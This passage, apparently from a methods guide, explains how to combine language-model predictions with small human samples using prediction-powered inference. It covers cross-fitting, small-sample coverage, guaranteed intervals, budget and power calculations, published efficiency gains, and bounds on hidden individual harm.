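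Adding another model is guaranteed not to hurt in large samples, but in small ones it can reduce the coverage of the confidence intervals. In one study of attitudes to cancel culture, with 50 participants, using one language model lowered the variance by about 6% compared with the standard adjusted estimator, four models by nearly 12%, and seven by around 16%. But each extra model adds another weight for the researchers to estimate from the same 50 people. With five to seven models, coverage was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than with one or two, and it reached 95% only with 200 participants. Combinations of up to three models showed no such loss.

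## Checking the interval when few people answered

In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos and colleagues claim that tuned intervals "always improve" on human-only ones, but they prove this only as the number of participants approaches infinity. Researchers most want help from predictions when they have few participants. Mani, Xu, Lipton and Oberst study that case in *No Free Lunch* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) and find that tuning can make an estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone.

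### One small sample with two jobs

The same few answers must be used to estimate both the share of readers misled and the covariance that sets lambda, which determines how much to rely on the model.

Suppose the model's predictions are unrelated to the answers, so the best lambda is zero. Among 20 people, the predictions and answers will still correlate by chance, typically at about 0.23 in either direction. The team can't tell this from a real relationship, so it sets lambda away from zero and shifts its estimate by lambda times the gap between the two average predictions, which adds noise. With 200 people, the typical chance correlation is only 0.07, so the shift is much smaller.

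Cross-fitting avoids applying lambda to the same answers it was estimated from. The team splits its participants at random into two halves, applies the lambda estimated from each half to the other half's answers, and averages the two resulting estimates.

Each lambda is now independent of the answers it adjusts, so the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The drawback is that each lambda is estimated from only half the people.

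### The four parts of the variance

Mani and colleagues derive the exact variance of the cross-fitted estimate of a mean. Their formula holds for almost any distribution of answers and predictions, but it assumes a prediction-only sample so large that its average has no sampling error. The variance has four parts, and the last two columns give the value of each part, in millionths, for the running case with 200 people and with 20.

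| Part | Formula | 200 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only variance | var(Y)/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| Gain from the predictions | −cov(Y, f)²/(n var(f)) | −252 | −2,521 |
| Loss from estimating the covariance | (expected squared error of the estimated covariance)/(n var(f)) | +10 | +1,126 |
| Link between the halves | 2k²/(n² var(f)²) | +0.4 | +42 |
| Total | | 808 | 9,147 |

The large-sample formula combines the human-only variance and the gain. Both are proportional to 1/n, so their ratio is the same for 20 people as for 200.

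Cutting the sample to a tenth makes the loss over a hundred times larger, because the loss includes the error in the estimated covariance, which also grows with fewer people. With 20 people, the loss cancels nearly half of the gain.

The errors of the two half-estimates are slightly correlated because each half's answers are used both in its own estimate and to set the other half's lambda. Averaging the two estimates therefore cancels a little less noise than if they were independent. The quantity k is the average of (Y − mean of Y)(f − mean of f)². It is zero for normally distributed data and for yes-or-no predictions that split evenly.

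Overall, the predictions remove 23% of the variance with 200 people and 13% with 20. The large-sample formula would give 24% for both.

### How good the predictions must be

If the expected squared error of the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance itself, the loss exceeds the gain and the team would do better without the model. For normally distributed data, the expected squared error from m people is

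(cov(Y, f)² + var(Y) var(f))/(m − 1)

Setting this below cov(Y, f)² and rearranging gives rho² > 1/(m − 2). With cross-fitting, m is n/2, so |rho| must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2). If the team estimates lambda from everybody at once, m is n and the threshold is 1/√(n − 2). By 1981, operations researchers had found the same variance inflation for control variates with normal data.

If the predictions are useless, the cross-fitted variance is 1 + 2/(n − 2) times the human-only variance, whatever the distribution. The table shows this increase beside the thresholds. Its last two columns show the results of the normal formula for two correlations from earlier studies, 0.29 for reactions to Serbian social media posts and 0.12 for the organ donation experiment.

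| People (n) | rho needed without cross-fitting | rho needed with cross-fitting | Extra variance if predictions are useless | Change in variance at rho = 0.29 | Change in variance at rho = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | +11.1% | +3.6% | +9.8% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | +4.2% | −3.9% | +2.8% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | +2.0% | −6.2% | +0.6% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.4% | −8.0% | −1.0% |

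A model with a correlation of 0.29 starts to help at about 28 people, and one with 0.12 at about 143. The medical summaries team has 200 people, so a model needs a correlation above 0.10 to help, and the team can expect to lose at most about 1% of its precision. In the experiment with two versions of each summary, an estimator with a separate weight for each version has only 100 people per weight, so the row for 100 people applies. This agrees with the mixedsubjects simulation, in which noise predictions raised the variance of the most flexible estimator by 1.6%.

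Having a limited number of predictions raises the threshold only slightly. Without cross-fitting, the threshold becomes 1/√(n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1)), which is still 0.24 for 20 people and 200 predictions. The exact results apply only to means. Tuning uses the same averaging step for regression coefficients, so the same loss should appear there, but its size is harder to calculate.

For yes-or-no answers, a team can replace the normal formula with a calculation based on three guesses: how often the model predicts that an answer is wrong, how often those predictions are right, and how often the model is right when it predicts that an answer is correct. In an illustration by Mani and colleagues, the best method depended on the guesses with 20 labels, but tuning was best across the whole plausible range with 50.

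With very few people, a lambda fixed in advance can reduce the variance more than an estimated one because it has no estimation error. In the running case with 20 people, a fixed lambda of 0.3 would remove 21% of the variance, compared with 13% for the cross-fitted version. But a fixed lambda doesn't adapt to the data. If the predictions were useless, a lambda of 0.3 would add 10% to the variance however many people took part, while the penalty from cross-fitting shrinks as the sample grows. A fixed lambda therefore makes sense only if the team has good evidence about rho from elsewhere.

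### What goes wrong without cross-fitting

Skipping the split lets the team estimate lambda from all of its participants, which is why the threshold is lower. But it also creates a bias and makes the reported interval too narrow.

The bias appears because lambda and the size of the adjustment depend on the same people. In the running case, the model predicts a wrong answer for 40% of readers. If the sample happens to include more of these readers than usual, its predictions vary more, so the estimated covariance and lambda tend to be larger and the downward adjustment is too strong. If it includes fewer, lambda tends to be smaller and the upward adjustment is too weak. Both errors lower the estimate, so it is slightly too low on average. For yes-or-no predictions the bias is −lambda × (1 − 2p)/n, where p is the share of readers for whom the model predicts a wrong answer. That is half a percentage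 point with 20 people and a twentieth of a point with 200. For normally distributed data the bias is zero, because the sample covariance is then independent of the averages.

The interval is a more serious problem. Researchers usually treat the estimated lambda as if they had known it beforehand. With plentiful predictions, the estimated variance is then

(estimated var(Y) − (estimated covariance)²/var(f))/n

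The formula subtracts a square divided by a positive number from the human-only variance, so its estimate can never be larger than that variance. The interval is therefore narrower even when the predictions are pure noise. With 20 people, normal data and pure-noise predictions, the true variance is about 5% higher than the human-only variance, but the formula's estimate is about 5% lower on average. Another common method takes the variance of Y − lambda × f directly from the sample. It also gives a smaller variance than the human-only one, unless the predictions' variance in the sample is more than twice their variance in the population.

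Mani and colleagues measured how often the intervals contained the truth, using protein data that Angelopoulos and colleagues had also used. The predictions came from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, and correlated with the true labels at 0.81, compared with 0.5 in the running case. They took the average of the full dataset as the truth and drew 50,000 small labelled samples from it, each time treating the rest as unlabelled. With 20 labels and no cross-fitting, the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time, even though the predictions were very good.

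Cross-fitted and human-only intervals both had better coverage than prediction-powered intervals without cross-fitting. When the researchers degraded the predictions to a correlation of 0.48, cross-fitted intervals matched the coverage of human-only ones, but the version without cross-fitting still had lower coverage. It also had lower coverage on a second dataset, of galaxy images. However, the researchers mention drawing twice as many labels for sample-splitting, so cross-fitting may have had an advantage in these comparisons.

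In the same tests, the version without cross-fitting tended to have the smaller average error, and its estimates began to beat the human-only ones at about 10 labels, compared with 20 for cross-fitting. A team that needs only a best guess could reasonably skip cross-fitting, but one that reports an interval should use it, because the variance is then computed from answers that weren't used to choose lambda, and a harmful lambda widens the interval as it should. Estimating each lambda from nine tenths of the people instead of half should reduce the added error, though the exact formula covers only a split into two halves.

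### Intervals that hold at any sample size

Cross-fitting doesn't fix the multiplier 1.96, which assumes that the average of the answers is roughly normal. That can be a poor assumption with 20 people, particularly for rare outcomes. In an appendix to the original paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues give intervals that avoid the assumption and have at least the stated coverage at any sample size. They need only a known lower and upper limit for the outcome, such as 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no answer. For the running case, the procedure is:

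1. Divide the permitted 5% chance of error, for example into 1% for the average prediction and 4% for the model's average error.
2. Compute a 99% interval for the average prediction from the 2,000 cases, whose values lie between 0 and 1.
3. Compute a 96% interval for the average of f − Y from the 200 people, whose values lie between −1 and 1.
4. Subtract the highest plausible error from the lowest plausible average prediction to get the lower end, and the lowest plausible error from the highest plausible average prediction to get the upper end.

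The chance that at least one of the two intervals misses is at most 5%, so the final interval has at least 95% coverage, however bad the model is. The same procedure works for a median when applied to the share of answers below each candidate value. They advise against the equivalent for linear regression because its intervals are unnecessarily wide.

Steps 2 and 3 can use any interval for an average that holds in small samples. The paper uses one that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). The method tests each candidate value for the average, say 50%, with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money, puts half on the true average being higher and half on its being lower, and bets on each answer in turn. If the average is 50%, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most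 1 in 20. The interval excludes every candidate for which the money reaches 20 units and keeps the rest.

With 200 yes-or-no answers, the rule for sizing bets gives a stake of about 0.4 per answer. Half of the money goes on the bet that the average is below 50%. Each right answer (coded 0) multiplies that half by 1.2, and each wrong answer (coded 1) multiplies it by 0.8. If the true share of wrong answers is 30%, it takes roughly 60 answers to exclude 50%.

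The guarantee makes the interval wider. These half-widths are for the running example and use the untuned estimate (lambda at 1), since the procedure above has no tuning weight. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the data, while Bernstein's also uses the variance, which is assumed known here.

| Interval | Plus or minus |
|---|---|
| Human-only, normal approximation | 6.4 points |
| Human-only, exact for yes-or-no answers | 6.6 |
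| Untuned, normal approximation | 6.9 |
| Untuned, normal approximation with the 5% divided | 9.7 |
| Untuned, guaranteed by Bernstein's inequality | 14 |
| Untuned, guaranteed by Hoeffding's inequality | 23 |

The betting interval adapts to the variance of the data, so its width should be closer to the Bernstein figure than to Hoeffding's. Some of the width comes from dividing the 5% and adding two intervals end to end, which assumes that both are wrong in the same direction. A team can avoid this extra width if it only wants the share for a fixed list of cases and has predictions for all of them. The average prediction is then exact, the whole 5% can be used for the interval on the model's error, and the Bernstein half-width falls to about 10 points. Fixing lambda at 0.43 beforehand, while still dividing the 5%, also gives a half-width of about 10 points.

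All of these guaranteed intervals are wider than the exact human-only one, which is only slightly wider than the normal approximation. Exact intervals for a share require answers that take only two values, but the model's error takes three. Even a model that was right 19 times out of 20 would give a Bernstein half-width of about 9 points with 2,000 predictions. A team that needs a strict guarantee for a yes-or-no question with 200 people should use the human answers alone.

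Predictions are more likely to narrow the interval when answers are on a scale, because the human-only interval then also needs a method such as betting. In an appendix to *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès apply the betting interval to post-election survey data, using the model to help choose which people to ask. Their intervals were narrower than human-only ones with the same guarantee. Coverage was above the nominal level for every method, which suggests the intervals were wider than necessary.

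Better methods may not make the interval much narrower. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) report in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that the betting interval is narrower in large samples than existing intervals that estimate the variance from the data. They also prove that its width matches the theoretical minimum apart from a constant factor and a logarithmic term.

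### A short check before and after the study

A team can test its planned interval before it recruits anyone, and the test takes a few lines of code.

1. **Choose the method.** Estimate rho from a pilot or an existing dataset, and compare it with the threshold for the planned number of people. If it is clearly above, use the cross-fitted tuned estimate. If it is near or below, use the human answers alone. Write the choice into the preregistration, including how the code splits the participants.
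2. **Test the coverage by resampling.** For yes-or-no answers, build an artificial population from the four possible combinations of prediction and answer. In the running case these are 23% (both wrong answers), 7% (only the person is wrong), 17% (only the model predicts a wrong answer) and 53% (neither), and the true share misled is 30%. Draw 200 people with answers and 2,000 with predictions only, compute the interval exactly as planned, and record whether it contains 30%. Over 10,000 repetitions, a correct 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time, give or take about 0.4 points. Then repeat the test with a useless model and with a much rarer outcome. For answers on a scale, a large existing dataset with both answers and predictions can serve as the population, as the protein data did for Mani and colleagues.
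3. **Act on the result.** If coverage is too low, recruit more people or switch to an interval with a guarantee, and run the test again. The test can't detect volunteers who differ from the target population or people who drop out, because it draws both samples from the same artificial population.
4. **Report both estimates.** Give the human-only and the tuned estimate with their intervals, along with lambda and rho, and say which one the preregistration named as the main result. In the running case, if both samples come from the same population, the two estimates should differ by less than about 3 points in 95% of studies. A larger difference is a reason to check how the team drew the samples, not a reason to pick the more convenient number.

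## Deciding how many people and predictions to buy

The prediction correlation, rho, determines how much precision the predictions add. A team that has estimated rho from a pilot can use it to decide how to split its budget between people, who are expensive, and predictions, which are cheap but much less informative.

### What the predictions are worth in people

*Effective sample size* is the number of human participants that alone would give the same precision as the people and the predictions together. The tuned estimate multiplies the human-only variance by 1 − rho² × N/(n + N), so

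effective sample size = n / (1 − rho² × N/(n + N))

In the running case this is 200/(1 − 0.25 × 2,000/2,200) = 259.

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) derives the effective sample size for prediction-powered inference. It depends on a correlation that the paper calls the *PPI correlation* and proposes as a measure of how far predictions can stand in for people. For a mean or a share, the PPI correlation is rho. For a regression coefficient, it is the correlation between what a person's real answer and predicted answer each contribute to that coefficient, which can differ greatly from rho. Suppose a model predicts from age alone, giving everyone over 60 a 35% chance of being misled and everyone younger a 25% chance. Its predictions correlate with the real answers at about 0.11, so they help slightly in estimating the overall share. For the gap between the age groups,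 the PPI correlation is zero, because the uncertainty about the gap comes from differences among readers in the same age group, who all get the same prediction.

With unlimited predictions, the effective sample size is n/(1 − rho²). For 200 people, that gives:

| rho | Effective sample size | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (organ donation experiment) | 203 | 1.5% |
| 0.29 (reactions to Serbian posts) | 218 | 9% |
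| 0.35 | 228 | 14% |
| 0.50 (running case) | 267 | 33% |
| 0.71 | about 400 | double |
| 0.95 | about 2,000 | tenfold |

The number of people a model's predictions can add depends on the size of the study and the number of predictions. In a study of n people, predictions can add the equivalent of at most n × rho²/(1 − rho²) more people, no matter how many predictions the team buys. At a correlation of 0.35, that is 28 people for a study of 200 and about 1,400 for a study of 10,000. N predictions can also add the equivalent of at most rho² × N people, regardless of how many people take part, so at 0.35 each prediction adds at most an eighth of a person.

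### Splitting a budget

Write M for the number of cases with a prediction, including the participants, so that M = n + N. The variance of the tuned estimate then becomes

var(Y) × ((1 − rho²)/n + rho²/M)

The predictions account for a share rho² of the variance in people's answers. All M cases help average out that share, but only the n people help average out the rest.

Suppose a person costs c and a prediction costs d. An extra dollar spent on people lowers the bracket by (1 − rho²)/(n² × c), and an extra dollar spent on predictions lowers it by rho²/(M² × d). At the best split these two are equal, since otherwise the team could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. Solving for the ratio gives

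predictions per person = M/n = √(rho²/(1 − rho²) × c/d)

With this split, the variance divided by that of a human-only study with the same budget is

(√(1 − rho²) + rho × √(d/c))²

At $5 a person, $0.01 a prediction and a correlation of 0.35, the best ratio is √(0.1396 × 500) = 8.4 predictions per participant, one for the participant and 7.4 for people who don't take part. The variance ratio is (0.9367 + 0.0157)² = 0.907, so the variance is about 9% lower than if the team spent the same budget only on people. Setting the variance ratio to 1 gives the break-even correlation, 2√(d/c)/(1 + d/c), which is 0.089 at these prices. Below that correlation, the team should spend everything on people.

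The following table applies the formulas to a budget of $1,000, which would pay for 200 people without a model:

| rho | People | Predictions, including those for participants | Effective sample size | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.09 | 200 | 0 | 200 | none |
| 0.12 | 199 | 540 | 201 | −0.4% |
| 0.29 | 197 | 1,340 | 213 | −6% |
| 0.35 | 197 | 1,640 | 220 | −9% |
| 0.50 | 195 | 2,520 | 253 | −21% |
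| 0.71 | 191 | 4,280 | 367 | −45% |
| 0.90 | 183 | 8,450 | 882 | −77% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, more than 90% of the budget goes to people. These figures treat lambda as known. At a correlation of 0.12, estimating lambda from about 200 people adds roughly 0.3% to the variance, or twice that with cross-fitting, which would cancel most or all of the 0.4% gain.

The team doesn't need the exact best ratio of predictions to people. At a correlation of 0.35, any ratio from 4 to 20 predictions per person lowers the variance by at least 8%. The team would do better to ignore the model only above about 69 predictions per person.

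The price of a prediction matters more. Sending a large model a long prompt with a person's full interview might cost 10 cents. That would raise the break-even correlation to 0.28 and cut the gain at a correlation of 0.35 to less than 3%. The descriptions of people may also cost money. If a survey company charged enough for them to bring the cost to 50 cents a case, the break-even correlation would be 0.57, which is higher than the correlation in the running case.

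The Python package ppi_py does this calculation, with separate prices for a person, a prediction and a description. It finds the most precise mix for a given budget, or the cheapest mix for a target effective sample size. When people alone would be cheaper, its answer includes no predictions. For a target of 259 and a correlation of 0.5, the cheapest mix costs about $1,022, against $1,295 for people alone. In an experiment, the best split also depends on the estimator, because some estimators need two predictions for each simulated reader. The software released with *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* helps researchers choose the estimator and the split together.

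### Starting from the effect to detect

Often a team starts with the smallest difference it needs to detect, and the number of available cases, N, is fixed. The service may have published only 2,000 summaries, or a panel may have only 2,000 profiles on file. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) takes N as given and solves for the number of people needed to detect that difference.

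Suppose the service's old summaries misled 30% of readers, and the team wants to know whether the new ones differ by 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the customary 5% threshold, the difference must be 2.8 standard errors. The standard error, S, can therefore be at most 1.78 points, which takes var(Y)/S² = 660 people without predictions. Setting the tuned variance equal to S² and solving for n gives

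n = (var(Y) − S²N + √((var(Y) − S²N)² + 4 S²N var(Y)(1 − rho²))) / (2S²)

At a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 529 people with 2,000 predictions and 495 with unlimited predictions. The second figure follows a rule of thumb from Chen and colleagues, in which the number of people needed falls by a share equal to the square of the correlation (rho²), here a quarter. At a correlation of 0.35, the study needs 598 people with 2,000 predictions and 579 with unlimited predictions.

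The team has to recruit more people than this if some won't finish. The *Interactive PPI Sample Size Calculator* for Chen and colleagues' pppower software divides the number by one minus the expected share of missing answers, so 529 becomes 623 if 15% drop out. This restores the planned precision but doesn't remove any bias from dropout.

In an experiment, the same reasoning applies to each version of the text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% in the share of readers misled, the team needs 291 readers per version without predictions, or 218 with plentiful predictions and a correlation of 0.5. The earlier experiment, with 100 readers per version, had about a 38% chance of detecting a drop of that size without predictions and about a 46% chance with them, so even with predictions it was more likely to miss the drop than to detect it.

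If each reader answers under both conditions, the correlation that matters is between the change in a reader's answer and the predicted change. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation within either condition. For example, a model may predict accurately which readers are easily confused but not which ones an extra sentence would help.

All these plans depend on a guess at rho, and a small pilot gives a poor one. If a pilot of 50 people shows a correlation of 0.35, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.57, and the gain with unlimited predictions anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. A team that recruited 218 readers per version in the hope of a correlation of 0.5 would have a 72% chance of detecting the drop if the true correlation were 0.3, and a 68% chance if the predictions were useless. It is safer to plan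 the human sample with a value near the low end of the plausible range, since extra predictions are cheap to add later and extra people may not be. (The team has to make that decision without looking at the results.)

Published accuracy figures can replace a pilot, but only after they are converted to a correlation. Chen and colleagues give the formula for yes-or-no answers, which requires the share of people who are misled as well as the model's accuracy. For example, a model might correctly identify 90% of misled readers and 90% of the others. If 30% of readers are misled, the correlation between its predictions and their answers is 0.77, and the effective sample size grows by a factor of 2.5. If 10% are misled, the correlation is only 0.62 and the factor is 1.6, because a larger share of the readers the model flags were not misled.

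### What studies have gained

Broska and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whose lives a self-driving car should spare. They combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones to estimate how various factors affect people's choices. Hullman and colleagues report that the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275. By the formula, 1 − 10,000/11,275 = 0.113 must equal rho² × 100,000/110,000, so the correlation was about 0.35. At a cent each, the 110,000 predictions would cost $1,100 and add the equivalent of 1,275 human decisions, which is worthwhile only if a human decision costs more than about 86 cents. With the best split between human decisions and predictions, the threshold falls to about 31 cents. One participant can judge many dilemmas, so a decision may well cost less than either threshold.

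In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used two American surveys to test a study much closer in size to the one on medical summaries. In the first, a national health survey, about 8,500 people had listed everything they ate in a day, and the estimand was the average energy intake. They took two questions from the second, the Pew Research Center's panel. One was whether people's standard of living is better than their parents' was, with complete answers from 691 people. The other was whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions, with complete answers from 643. The researchers kept 100 human answers for each question, used only predictions for everyone else, and compared the estimates with the full data.

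They produced the predictions in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the gains in effective sample size with the tuned estimator:

| How the model made its predictions | Energy intake | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic details | 6.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| From those and a summary of the person's earlier answers | 14.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
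| After fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| After fine-tuning on other Pew questions | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

With lambda fixed at 1, every combination did 14% to 73% worse than the 100 answers alone. In the worst case, 100 people and thousands of predictions gave the same precision as 27 people alone.

The smallest gains in the table may not be real. The usual variance formula treats lambda as known, so with 100 people it would show a gain of about 1% even if the predictions were pure noise. The largest gain, 14.2%, implies a correlation of about 0.35, the same as in the Moral Machine study. It came from the only question the survey had already asked the same people, so the model's summary of each person could draw on what they had eaten on another day. A team with such data could use the earlier answer itself as the prediction, but the study doesn't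 report how much precision that would have added.

The results of Krsteski and colleagues don't support their claim that the most biased methods gave the largest gains. On energy intake, the method that gained 14.2% missed the true average by 82% before correction, while the method with the largest miss, 181%, had the smallest gain. The gain depends only on how well the predictions track differences between people, so a model can come close to the population average and still provide little gain. The model fine-tuned on the same survey missed by only 7% and gained 2.8%.

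The gains also shrank as the number of human answers rose from 50 to 200. For the Pew questions, this follows from the formula, because each additional participant leaves one fewer case with only a prediction. With 691 people in all and a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives a gain of 6.2% with 50 participants and 4.6% with 200.

In a separate test, Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers on energy intake between fine-tuning the model and correcting its predictions. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more answers for fine-tuning gave larger efficiency gains but also more bias and uncertainty. They recommend using most answers for correction.

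Suppose the correlation is 0.35 without fine-tuning, predictions are plentiful, and the team also averages the fine-tuning answers as a separate human-only estimate. Fine-tuning on 200 of the 1,000 answers is then worthwhile if it raises the correlation to 0.39, but fine-tuning on 800 is worthwhile only if it raises the correlation to 0.64. Cross-fitting, which uses every answer for both fine-tuning and estimation, would lower these thresholds, but Krsteski and colleagues didn't test it.

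*Validating language models as study participants* (Hullman, 2025) put the gains in existing demonstrations on human subjects at no more than about 15%, even where simulated answers far outnumbered human ones. Both studies above date from 2025 or earlier, and the models in the survey study were small even then. A better model could raise the correlation. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.5 would increase the gain in effective sample size from 14% to 33%, but doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of 0.71.

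### How predictable people are

Part of the shortfall may come from the people rather than the model, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. The *test-retest correlation*, r, is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions.

Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable part, which the person would bring to the question on any day, and a passing part that is unrelated from one occasion to the next. Two answers by the same person then share only the stable part, so r is the stable part's share of the variance. The best conceivable model would predict the stable part exactly. Its correlation with the answers would be √r, so rho² can't exceed r, and

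largest possible gain in effective sample size = 1/(1 − r)

Doubling the effective sample size therefore requires r to be at least 0.5, and a tenfold gain requires at least 0.9. The limit would be higher for a model that had information about the temporary part, such as the person's mood that day.

For yes-or-no answers the limit can be low. In the earlier example, a fifth of readers have a 75% chance of being misled, three tenths a 35% chance and half a 9% chance. If each reader's chance stays the same and a second attempt is independent of the first, 71% of readers would give the same answer twice, but the test-retest correlation would be only 0.30. Even a model that predicted every reader's exact chance would multiply the effective sample size by only 1.43, so the 200 participants would count for at most about 286.

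The same example shows why accuracy relative to people's own consistency is a poor guide to the gain. Hullman and colleagues describe digital twins that predicted people's answers to behavioural economics experiments 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers. In the example, a model that predicted that every reader would answer correctly would be right 70% of the time, or 99% as often as the readers' own second answers. Its predictions would add no precision because they would all be identical.

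Hullman and colleagues cite long-standing research on survey answers to argue that such limits are common. Only a minority of people may hold coherent views on social and political issues, so knowing someone's attitude on one issue may not help to predict another. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains from labelling text and images, where people who apply the same rules mostly agree. They also attribute the limits partly to statistical methods that don't always make the best use of the data, and expect better methods to help. Better methods can add little when both answers and predictions are yes or no. Chen and colleagues note that the tuned estimator is then already as precise in large samples as any estimator that uses only that prediction can be. Better methods could help more if answers are on a scale, or if the methods use more of what the team knows about each person.

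### Whether the gain repays the trouble

Hullman raised an early version of the main objection in *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), writing that even if a simulation turns out to match people well, researchers will have had to collect enough human results to find that out. Hullman and colleagues later applied this point to the corrected estimate, asking whether a team with enough human answers to measure the model's bias reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone.

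In the running case, the sample of 200 people gives the share misled to within 6.4 points either way and the model's average error slightly less precisely, to within 6.6. The tuned estimate still gains some precision because it gives the predictions less than half their full weight, so it needs less correction. Hullman and colleagues say that, in their experience, researchers don't always recognise that no method guarantees an unbiased estimate from one finite sample. The correction is right on average over many studies, but it can be several points off in any one of them.

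At a correlation of 0.35, the best split of a $1,000 budget lowers the variance by 9%, which is worth about $93. To get this gain, the team has to obtain descriptions of 1,400 people who don't take part, write and fix a prompt, and check that both samples come from the same population. A mistake can easily outweigh the gain. With lambda at about 0.29, a 3.4-point difference between the model's average predictions for the two samples would add as much error as the predictions remove, if the difference came from anything but chance. In the earlier example, giving the model fuller descriptions of the participants than of everyone else produced a 6-point difference.

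But the saving grows with the budget, while most of the work doesn't. Suppose the team must recruit patients through clinics at $500 each. At the same correlation, the best split is about 84 predictions per person, and the saving on a study of 200 patients is about $12,000. Hullman and colleagues accept the method as a natural step for high-stakes subjects such as health interventions, where researchers badly need precision and have limited money. They also mention studies of small effects, of many conditions, and of interactions. To find out whether the added sentence helps older readers 10 points more than younger ones, the team would need four times as many people as for the 10-point effect itself, or about 2,330. With a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 predictions costing $300 would save about 550 people, or some $2,700.

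This reply is weaker when participants are hard to find and therefore expensive. Hullman and colleagues report that models often predict members of disadvantaged or under-represented groups less accurately. When Cui and colleagues reran 156 experiments with simulated participants, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for studies on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. A team that studies a small minority may therefore gain a lot from each extra effective participant, but its model's predictions may correlate too weakly with people's responses to supply many.

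For a quick online survey at $5 a person, with correlations like those measured so far, the team should spend the money on more people. The method becomes worthwhile when a study costs tens of thousands of dollars, or when the researchers already hold good records on many people who won't take part. A pilot of a few dozen people is too small to show whether the method is worthwhile for a particular study, unless the correlation is well above 0.35. Existing data on similar questions, with hundreds of answers to compare with the model's predictions, would be a better basis for the decision.

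## Asking what the interval says about individuals and rare harms

In the running case, the tuned interval for the share of readers misled runs from 25.3% to 36.4%. Its 95% coverage over repeated studies applies only to that share, a single number describing a population. Song and colleagues list the usual targets of prediction-powered inference as population means, regression coefficients and treatment effects, which also describe populations.

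It does not follow that a given reader has a chance of between 25% and 36% of misunderstanding a summary, or that a given summary misleads that share of its readers. The overall share is 30% in each of these three populations:

| Population | A given reader | A given summary |
|---|---|---|
| Every reader has the same chance with every summary | misled 30% of the time | misleads 30% of readers |
| Some readers misunderstand everything | misled always or never | misleads 30% of readers |
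| Some summaries mislead everybody | misled 30% of the time | misleads everybody or nobody |

If 200 people each read a different summary, their answers follow the same distribution in all three populations. So recruiting more people this way narrows the interval around 30% but doesn't show which population is the real one. The interval is correct even in the third population, where 30% of the summaries mislead every reader.

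### Equal averages can hide harm

An experiment that compares two texts has a similar blind spot. Suppose the team now asks about a more serious outcome, whether a reader would stop taking a prescribed medicine after reading the summary. The original version leads 5% of readers to say yes, and so does the revised version. The average effect of the revision is zero, but three very different situations could produce it:

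| | Both versions harm | Only the original harms | Only the revision harms | Neither harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people are vulnerable to both | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| The two reactions are unrelated | 0.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.25% |
| Different people are vulnerable to each | 0% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Each reader sees only one version, so all three rows produce the same data. Write p0 for the harm rate under the original and p1 for the rate under the revision. The share of readers whom the revision harms and the original would not have harmed lies between

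max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0)

The share can't exceed p1, the proportion of people whom the revision harms, or 1 − p0, the proportion whom the original leaves unharmed. It must be at least p1 − p0, because no more than p0 can be harmed by both versions. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these limits are the tightest possible when the data contain only the two rates. In the earlier experiment, the added sentence lowered the share of readers misled from 30% to 20%. If those rates are exact, anywhere from 0% to 20% of all readers could have been misled by the revision but not by the original.

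More predictions can make the estimates of p0 and p1 more precise, but this range remains even when both rates are known exactly. Since the model can predict both answers for the same reader, the team might instead count the simulated readers it predicts would be harmed only by the revision. But correcting that count would require people who had answered both versions independently, and nobody can read the second version as if they had not read the first, so the count would be an uncorrected plug-in estimate.

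Knowing more about the readers can tighten the limits on the share newly harmed. Kallus shows that the tightest limits come from calculating them separately for each kind of reader and averaging the results. Suppose the revision lowers the harm rate from 8% to 2% among readers over 60 and raises it from 2% to 8% among younger ones, and the groups are the same size. The average effect is still zero, but the revision must newly harm at least 6% of the younger group, which is 3% of all readers. The upper limit is still 5%. To lower it, the team would have to identify readers whom either version is likely to harm. If all the harm fell on a group made up of one reader in 18, and each version harmed 90% of that group, the upper limit would drop to about 0.6%. The team could use the model's predictions to define such groups, but would need human answers to measure the harm rates within them.

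Kallus applied the method to an experiment in which French job seekers received standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The averages alone were consistent with the switch harming nobody. After Kallus accounted for participants' recorded characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero, and so was the lower end of its confidence interval. The switch must therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, but the data can't show exactly who they were.

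### When nobody in the sample is harmed

Suppose none of the 200 participants says they would stop taking their medicine. The team can then ask how high the true rate could be without making this result too unlikely. If the rate is R, the chance that n people all escape harm is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

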